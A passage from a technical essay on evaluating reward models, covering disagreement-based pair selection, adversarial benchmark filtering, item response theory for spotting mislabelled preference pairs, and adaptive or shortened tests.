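| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
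| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

The model in last place ranked first in the published RewardBench 2 table. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the model handles new and contentious cases.

A reward model that agrees with the judge on only 24.9% of these pairs could still do better than guessing on ordinary pairs. The two models being compared prefer opposite responses in each pair, so exactly one of them agrees with the judge, and their agreement averages 50% however good or bad they are. The ten figures in the table average 49.9%.

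**The scaling affects which pairs the method selects.** In the bread example, the rescaled scores of R1 and R2 give the A–B and A–C pairs the same discrepancy, 0.62, the largest of the six. R1 and R2 disagree about A–B, but both rank A–C correctly, so labelling A–C can't help compare them. Suppose R1 gives a gibberish response to some other prompt a score of −19.4. This makes its range ten times as wide and all its rescaled gaps a tenth as large. The discrepancy falls to 0.36 for A–B and rises to 0.96 for A–C, so the method would select A–C, although R1 ranks the bread responses as before. The 49.9% average suggests that Luo and colleagues rarely selected pairs on which the two models agreed, but their rescaling still influenced which disagreements they labelled.

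Selecting only the pairs with the largest discrepancies causes a more serious problem. Suppose two reward models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs and the first is right about 900 of them, which makes its accuracy 8 points higher. If the first model makes its few mistakes with high confidence and the second makes its many mistakes with low confidence, the ten largest discrepancies could all be mistakes by the first model. It would then lose 10–0 on the selected pairs. Weighting can't correct this, because every pair outside the top ten had no chance of selection. Li (2026) makes the same point in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* about benchmarks that exclude items by a fixed rule.

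Luo and colleagues report that their ranking hardly changed over five runs with new prompts and responses, while rankings from ten random pairs per match varied much more. Stability doesn't show that the ranking is right, since a biased method can produce the same wrong ranking every time. The random baseline was also weak, because if two models disagree on 11% of pairs, as A and B do, ten random pairs contain only about one that can separate them. Drawing ten pairs at random from those on which the two models disagree would have been a fairer comparison.

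Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge, but its choices usually matched those of other judges. On 200 of the selected pairs, it agreed with two other model judges at least 95% of the time and with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Random mistakes at that rate could not lower a good reward model's score to 24.9%. A preference that the judges and the researchers share could still affect the ranking. In one published case, about whether a lemming would survive jumping off a cliff, a Skywork reward model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. Both answers correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, so a user who wanted a quick answer might prefer the shorter one.

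Luo and colleagues' prompts, responses and judge all differ from those in RewardBench 2, so we can't tell how much of the change in the rankings came from selecting extreme pairs. They also didn't use the ten reward models to improve policies, which would have shown whether their ranking or the older one is more useful.

They did show that the selected pairs may be useful for training. They fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 such pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. However, the six subset scores they report for the fine-tuned model average only 58.0%. Scores improved on Mathematics and Ties but fell on Focus and Safety.

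### Filtering pairs against a model

Some builders make a test harder by removing the items that certain models get right, which puts those models at a disadvantage unrelated to their overall ability. In the pool of 90% wide pairs, suppose a builder keeps only the pairs that A ranks wrongly. A then scores 0%, and B scores 82% if its mistakes are independent of A's. If the builder instead keeps only the pairs that B ranks wrongly, B scores 0% and A scores 77%.

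In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a less extreme filter on four language-understanding datasets. They partly trained a language model, the adversary, and used its internal features to train many simple classifiers. They then removed every test item that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few such items remained. They did this with each of 18 adversaries and tested 18 fully trained models on every filtered set.

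Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (guessing would give 33%). But the ranking of the models changed with the adversary. A tested model built from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. Some of these changes were probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because many scores were close to chance. Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended more on the most doubtful labels.

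Li measured the effect when a builder uses a panel of models to choose which items to keep. Suppose the builder keeps an item if fewer than half of the panel solve it. One model's result changes the decision only when the other models' results leave the item on the borderline. The builder then keeps the item if that model fails it and drops the item if the model solves it. A model's own result can therefore never raise its score on the final test, as long as the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

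On a coding benchmark, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models, but by only 0.39 points when it had 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the same models on answers to differently worded prompts, which were not used in the vote. When four of the eight panel members came from one family of models, other models in that family also scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, than when the family had only one member on the panel.

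The effect can also change an actual ranking. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of general knowledge, removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly. Four of those models came from the Llama 2 family. Li compared 154 models on the retained questions and on the full set. The order clearly changed in 36 pairs, and in every case the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. MMLU-Pro also involved a later review of the questions, so the filter may not explain the whole change. Among models outside the family that scored clearly above chance, the order changed no more than it would with a random selection of questions.

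Filtering a test against one model does not necessarily make it hard for a better one. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied a Ukrainian examination for judges in which models could often pick the right answer without seeing the question. After he removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess this way, Haiku scored 20% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, still scored 52%. Similarly, pairs that an old reward model ranks wrongly may be easy for a new one, for reasons that have little to do with response quality.

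Filters can also favour the models that apply them. *RewardBench 2* discarded factual questions on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed, so either model would probably score higher on the remaining questions than on the original ones. This advantage is hard to measure. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares models from the families that filtered its questions with models from other families. But the filtering families include the strong Claude and GPT models, so a higher average could simply reflect their ability.

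Phang and colleagues still think adversarial selection can be a good way to build harder tests, provided the items cover the intended skill and nobody judges the difficulty by the adversary's own score. The best argument for using it on reward models is that a single confident mistake proves a weakness exists. The reward model described earlier gives its highest score to a rare kind of nonsense, which random pairs hardly ever expose. A second reward model that scored the nonsense very low would disagree with the first by a huge margin, so searching for the largest disagreements could expose the flaw within the first few labels. To learn how often the policy writes such nonsense, the developer would then need a random sample of its responses.

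## Psychometric analysis of preference pairs

When many reward models have ranked the same labelled pairs, their results contain information about the pairs as well as the models. A pair that every model ranks correctly can't help to compare them. If only the models that do best on the other pairs get a pair "wrong", its label may be wrong. Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities with tests, has a method for this kind of analysis called item response theory. Here the test-takers are reward models and the test items are comparison pairs.

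### Difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling

The two-parameter model gives each reward model an ability $\theta$ and each pair a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability that the reward model ranks the pair correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A program estimates all these values together from a table of which models got which pairs right. The scale is arbitrary, so analysts usually set the average ability of the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

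The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination $a$ measures how sharply the pair separates stronger models from weaker ones. If $b=0$ and $a=1.5$, models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 succeed with probabilities of 18%, 50% and 82%. If $a=0.3$, the probabilities are 43%, 50% and 57%, so the pair hardly separates the models.

Guessing gets half of all pairs right, but this formula lets the probability fall to zero. The four-parameter model adds a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$:

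$$P=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A very weak model succeeds with probability $c$ and a very able one with probability $d$. For pairs, $c$ is usually about 0.5, though it can be lower if the rejected response has an impressive style that weak models score highly. If the label is right, $d$ should be close to 1. A three-parameter item response model estimates $c$ and fixes $d$ at 1.

### Ability is a weighted accuracy

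Once we know $a$ and $b$ for every pair, we can estimate a new reward model's ability from its results. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it ranks pair $i$ correctly and 0 if not. In the two-parameter model, the ability that makes its results most likely satisfies

$$\sum_i a_i x_i=\sum_i a_i P_i(\theta)$$

The right-hand side rises with $\theta$, so a model's estimated ability depends only on the left-hand side, the sum of the discriminations of the pairs it got right. Suppose a test has four pairs with discriminations of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A model that misses only the first pair scores 4.5, and one that misses only the last scores 3, although both have 75% accuracy.

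*Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, warns that such scores are easy to misread if nobody states which meaning of capability they reflect. To estimate what share of the policy's own pairs a reward model will rank correctly, a developer still needs the model's ordinary accuracy on a random sample of those pairs.

### How much information a pair carries

A pair is useful for measuring ability if a small change in ability noticeably changes the chance of success. Fisher information compares the square of this rate of change with the variance of a right-or-wrong result:

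$$I(\theta)=\frac{[P'(\theta)]^2}{P(1-P)}$$

In the two-parameter model, $P'(\theta)=aP(1-P)$, so

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P)$$

For a pair with $a=1.5$ whose difficulty matches the reward model's ability, $P=0.5$ and the information is $2.25\times0.25=0.563$. If the pair is three units too easy, $P=0.989$ and the information is 0.024. The matched pair provides about 23 times as much information.

The information from independent pairs adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The standard error would be 0.13 with 100 matched pairs and 0.64 with 100 of the easy pairs. It would take about 2,300 easy pairs to reach 0.13.

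The best pairs for a weak reward model are therefore poor ones for a strong model. The table below shows three pairs, all with $a=1.5$, for a weak model with an ability of −1 and a strong model with an ability of 2.

| Pair | Weak, no floor | Strong, no floor | Weak, 50% floor | Strong, 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1) | 0.563 | 0.024 | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Medium (b = 0.5) | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.092 |
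| Hard (b = 2) | 0.024 | 0.563 | 0.0003 | 0.188 |

The columns with a floor are more realistic for pairs, because a model that guesses will rank half of them correctly. With this floor, a matched pair carries only a third as much information as it would without the floor. Pairs that are much too hard carry almost none, because the model is guessing. The most informative pair is slightly easy for the model, which has about an 81% chance of ranking it correctly. A test with one correct response among four has a floor of 25%, and a matched item carries 1.8 times as much information as a matched pair with the same discrimination.

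### Difficult pairs and close pairs

In the earlier calculations, a smaller true margin always made a pair harder. In item response theory, difficulty measures how able a model must be to rank the pair correctly, whatever makes the pair hard. For example, the RM-Bench pair in which one wrong word makes an explanation of Schrödinger's cat incorrect is probably difficult despite its wide margin.

A pair with almost no true margin may instead have low discrimination. If sensible people could prefer either response, strong reward models will probably disagree too, and whether they match the label will depend more on their preferences than on their ability. If the margin is small but real and the annotator chose the worse response, stronger models will disagree with the label more often than weaker ones, so the curve slopes down. A two-parameter item response model with positive discrimination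 can't fit a downward slope, so it has to treat the pair as extremely hard or uninformative, which hides the wrong label.

### Using the ceiling to find wrong labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the four-parameter model to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items. About 70% of the items came from four preference benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and the rest were multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics. Only six of the models were dedicated reward models; the others were language models prompted to judge the preference items.

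Land and Bikel first removed 1,822 items, mostly ones on which every language model gave the same answer. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success went along with success on the rest of the same subset. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 remaining items twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. Their indicator is

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(d=0)-\ell(d=1)$$

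where $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits. If $\Delta\ell$ is positive, a curve on which very able models reject the label fits better than one on which they accept it.

Suppose the weaker half of the models agree with a label 50% of the time and the stronger half 10% of the time. A falling curve that matched these rates would have an average log-likelihood of −0.51. A rising curve can do no better than a flat line at 30%, which gives −0.61, so $\Delta\ell$ would be about 0.10. If the weaker models instead agree 10% of the time and the stronger ones 50%, the overall failure rate is still 70%, but $\Delta\ell$ is negative and the pair looks merely hard.

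To check the method, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label. It judged 95% of the labels wrong among the 200 items with the highest $\Delta\ell$, excluding those where it considered both answers acceptable. It judged 81% of the 874 items with a positive $\Delta\ell$ to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the other items.

Counting failures worked less well but still found many wrong labels. Of the 200 items that the models failed most often, 73.5% had wrong labels by the same standard. A hard test built from those items would mostly measure agreement with wrong labels, and it could rank reward models in the wrong order. If the models' errors were independent of the label errors, a reward model that ranked 90% of such pairs correctly would score about 31%, while one that ranked 60% correctly would score about 45%. Anyone using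 the hardest pairs to compare reward models therefore needs to check the labels first.

### Where the wrong labels came from

Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found three main sources of bad labels. The most common was the use of a proxy for quality when constructing the pairs, such as a format-checking program or an older model judge. In one pair about business etiquette in Japan, the chosen response says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected one gives ordinary advice about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel attribute that label to an older judge's preference for verbose responses.

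Other benchmarks had copied their errors from earlier datasets. If a builder reuses an old answer key without checking it, one mistake can reappear in many new pairs.

Some pairs had no single best response. In one RM-Bench pair, the user asks "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" and both responses are refusals that wrongly treat the question as a request about violence. Such pairs can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but a test that counts one refusal as correct and the other as wrong adds noise to the ranking.

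The share of flagged items was 1–3% in the mathematics parts of RM-Bench, 21% in the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and 32% in the part of RM-Bench where a concise correct chat response is paired with a more elaborate one containing an error. The share was 13% when the two chat responses had the same style.

That 32% could reflect wrong labels or a bias in the models. Land and Bikel argue that a very short response can be worse overall than a detailed one with a small error, so the label may be wrong. But RM-Bench is meant to detect reward models that prefer elaborate style to correct content. If models with higher estimated ability share that preference, the ceiling test will flag correct labels, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistake when it checks them. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out a bias that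 most of the models share.

The test also flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Land and Bikel treated the answer keys as correct. On these questions, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer, a pattern that a wrong label would also produce. A high $\Delta\ell$ is therefore a good reason for a person to review a pair, but not enough to reverse or delete it.

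### A reward model that agreed with the mistakes

An accurate reward model should usually disagree with a wrong label. On the preference items that the test flagged, most of the dedicated reward models agreed with the labels about as often as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The same model led the published RewardBench 2 table and came last on Luo and colleagues' disputed pairs.

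This may have raised its benchmark score. The test flagged about 10% of the items in RewardBench 2. If the 40-point gap applied to all of them, it would add about 4 percentage points to the score.

Land and Bikel suggest two explanations for the reward model's high agreement with the wrong labels. The model was trained on about 40 million pairs from public datasets, which may have included test items or their sources. Its developers may also have chosen data or model versions that did well on public benchmarks. A third possibility is that the model learned the same rule of thumb that produced the wrong labels, even if it wasn't trained on test items. The training data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can check for overlap. Still, any developer can run the same comparison on a new reward model, and unusually high agreement with known mistakes is a good reason to test the model on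 fresh pairs.

### Shorter tests and adaptive tests

If a few pairs carry most of the information, a short test might rank models nearly as well as the full one. The short test can be fixed, with every model given the same pairs, or adaptive, with each pair chosen based on the model's earlier answers.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test built using results from more than 3,000 language models. ATLAS starts with an item of average difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the next item at random from the five unused items that are most informative at that estimate. The test ends once the model has answered at least 30 items and the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

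On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used 41 of 5,600 items on average. Its ability estimates differed by 0.157 from those based on all the items, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. But when Li and colleagues converted ability back into accuracy, the typical error was 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items. The errors were also close on two other tests, at 4.8 points for ATLAS against 4.9 on one and 2.3 against 2.1 on the other. For estimating accuracy, ATLAS therefore used roughly half as many items as a simple random sample, a much smaller saving than the 90% or more it achieved relative to the full test.

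*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptive and random selection on six safety benchmarks. The last two columns give the Spearman correlation between the short test's ranking of held-out models and the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
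| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Adaptive selection clearly helped on three of the six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, random selection matched it at about 50 items, probably because the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items and a larger random sample often includes some of them. On SafetyBench, random selection did much better at the size shown. Each split held out only ten models, though Spagliardi and colleagues averaged over at least 70 random splits.

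Choosing items by discrimination, rather than choosing the hardest ones, also helps avoid mislabelled items, because a wrong label usually leads to low estimated discrimination. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), adaptive tests of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, while random tests of the same length contained 0.75.

All these short tests measured language models that answered questions or responded to safety prompts, not reward models that compared pairs of responses. *DualEval* (2026) is closer because it uses preferences, but its test-takers are the language models that write the responses. A reward model supplies the preferences between those responses, so a bias in the reward model would distort the language models' estimated abilities. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) treats model judges as test-takers, but analyses the scores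 they give, not their rankings of pairs.

The savings would also differ for reward models. A short test of a language model saves the cost of generating answers, but the main cost for an ordinary reward model is human labels. A builder must label the whole pool before estimating each pair's difficulty and discrimination, so selecting pairs this way saves no labels the first time. It makes more sense when a developer will use the same pairs many times and scoring them is expensive, as it is for generative reward models that write long assessments and for some agent trajectories.

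Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers and found no single percentage of items that builders can safely remove from every benchmark. They distinguish compression, which tries to reproduce the full test's result with fewer items, from repair, which removes faulty items and may change the result. Removing mislabeled items should sometimes change how a test ranks reward models, so agreement with the original ranking is the wrong way to judge a repaired test.

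### Agreement with the test or with results in use

Most of these methods favour items that agree with the rest of the test. ATLAS, for example, drops any item whose results correlate below 0.1 with the models' total scores. This removes many faulty items, but it assumes that the test as a whole measures the right thing.

Suppose the chosen response is longer in 90 of a test's 100 pairs and shorter in the other 10. If the reward models differ mainly in how much they reward length, those that do best on the 90 pairs will do worst on the 10. Each of the 10 will correlate negatively with the total score, so the filter will remove the pairs that could reveal the bias. The ceiling test may flag them as mislabelled.

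The alternative is to choose or weight items by how well they predict an outcome outside the test. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with 4,364 language models and 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. A model's score is a weighted sum of its results, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$. They chose the weights to reduce

$$\sum_{(A,B):\,A\text{ preferred to }B}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}\right)$$

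where each pair $(A,B)$ consists of two language models. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, applied to whole models instead of responses. The formula for $s$ has the same form as the weighted sum that determines ability in the two-parameter model, but here an item gets a large weight for predicting the outside preference.

As the outside preference, Gutierrez and colleagues used reward models' scores of the language models' responses to IFEval, an instruction-following test they excluded from the weighted questions. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. With a reward model for helpfulness as the target, the rank correlation was 0.33 with equal weights and 0.71 with the learned weights. The metabench and tinyBenchmarks methods, which choose questions that predict performance on the original benchmarks, reached only 0.33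 and 0.32. Both methods reproduced the original test well, including its weak relationship with the preference.

The two approaches can also be combined. When metabench first reduced the questions to about 1,500 and the new method weighted those, the correlation for models with at least 13 billion parameters was 0.68, compared with 0.67 when the new method weighted all the questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller benchmarks chosen with a form of item response theory agreed better with human preferences. Items that discriminate well may therefore sometimes predict an outside outcome without training on it.

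Gutierrez and colleagues state three limits. Their reward models are only proxies for what people want. The method needs a reliable ranking of some models to learn from, and if developers already have one, they may not need the benchmark. It also needs a benchmark that already correlates somewhat with the outcome. For one outcome with an initial correlation of 0.05, the learned weights raised the correlation only to 0.39.

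A developer of reward models would face a worse shortage of data. The natural outcome to measure is the quality of the policy after best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and each reward model gives only one such result. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when they added data without knowing which was most useful. Some groups of 20 or fewer models worked about as well, but the researchers found these groups by checking the final results and could not identify them in advance from the models' family or generation.

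RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts and reports PPO results for 17 reward models. Separate weights for each prompt could rank those models in any order, unless some of the models have redundant patterns of right and wrong answers. A good fit to the 17 results would therefore not be evidence that the weights predict PPO performance. It would be more realistic to learn a few weights for whole groups of pairs, such as factual errors or wide margins, and to test them on reward models from developers whose models were not used to choose the weights.

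### Whether one ability is enough

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an estimated ability doesn't automatically mean the same thing in different groups of models. For it to do so, the number of underlying abilities must be right, the items must be independent once we account for ability, the item response curves must fit the data, and the items must work the same way in each group.

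Preference pairs often violate the first condition. If all the curves rise with a single ability, the more able of two reward models must have the better chance of ranking each pair correctly. But on RewardBench, Starling-RM-34B was far better than Qwen1.5-14B-Chat on pairs with small margins and far worse on the largest group of adversarial pairs.

Land and Bikel found smaller departures. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each part of their data and found that dedicated reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on mathematics questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units. Their overall fit still predicted hidden results much better than each item's average success rate did. It was worst on the parts with the most flagged items, where wrong labels and a second ability would both worsen the fit.

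An analyst can estimate several abilities for each model, such as one for judging factual accuracy and another for resisting the influence of style. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines how many such factors underlie the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. But each extra ability adds at least one more value to estimate for every item, which requires more test-takers. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of pair is simpler and often sufficient.

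### Whether there are enough test-takers

The standard tools for item response theory come from human testing, where tests usually have many people and relatively few questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of items, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or form clusters.

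A single pair tested on ten reward models produces ten right-or-wrong results. Suppose those results have nothing to do with the models' ability, and a test builder keeps pairs whose correlation with the rest of the test is above 0.2. Nearly 30% of such pairs would pass by chance with ten independent models, compared with about 2% with 114.

Land and Bikel measured how their label test weakened as they removed models. Of the 100 items the test ranked most suspicious, 98% had wrong labels when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29, and 71% when it used 7. With 7 models, counting how many models failed each item did slightly better, at 75%. Land and Bikel had left out models with nearly identical results, but the remaining ones still shared training data and families, so 114 models provide less information than 114 independent test-takers would. A developer comparing a handful of reward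 models, several of them built on Llama, has much less information than that.

With so few models, simpler methods may be best. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares ways of shortening a benchmark and finds that a method based on random subsets does best with results from only a few models. Methods that learn from past results improve as more models are added, but the random-based method remains close to the best of them.

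Pairs must also be independent, but those that share a response are not. If the results of all nine RM-Bench pairs for a prompt were always identical, 900 pairs would provide only as much information as 100, and the true standard error would be three times the calculated one. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which builds test items from criteria for judging open-ended responses, describes the same risk for items made from one output. It recommends Yen's $Q_3$, which subtracts the predicted probability from each result and checks whether the remainders are correlated. For preference pairs, an analyst can apply $Q_3$ to pairs that share a response or keep only one pair per prompt.

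### Whether the values hold for newer models

A pair's difficulty and discrimination describe how a particular group of models handled it, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as permanent properties of the pair. Even if they stayed the same, a pair whose difficulty matched an older reward model's ability would provide about 94% less information about a model three units higher in ability, assuming a 50% guessing floor and $a=1.5$.

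Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on language models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones. The error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.091 when they held out a whole family of models. The error in reconstructed accuracy was 3.2 percentage points for the random split and 4.4 for the other two. These increases are moderate, but the later models all came from the same period of rapid releases, so a larger jump in ability could increase the error further.

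*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found a more serious problem when it compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Randomly sampling items and using regression to predict the missing results beat most of the more elaborate methods. When the tested models were stronger than those used for calibration, few methods beat the plain average on a random sample. The study tested language models on ordinary benchmarks, but reward models are likely to have the same problem, because developers most need the test for new models, which may fail in new ways. Keeping a random sample of pairs alongside the selected ones would let developers see when the old difficulty and discrimination values no longer predict results well.
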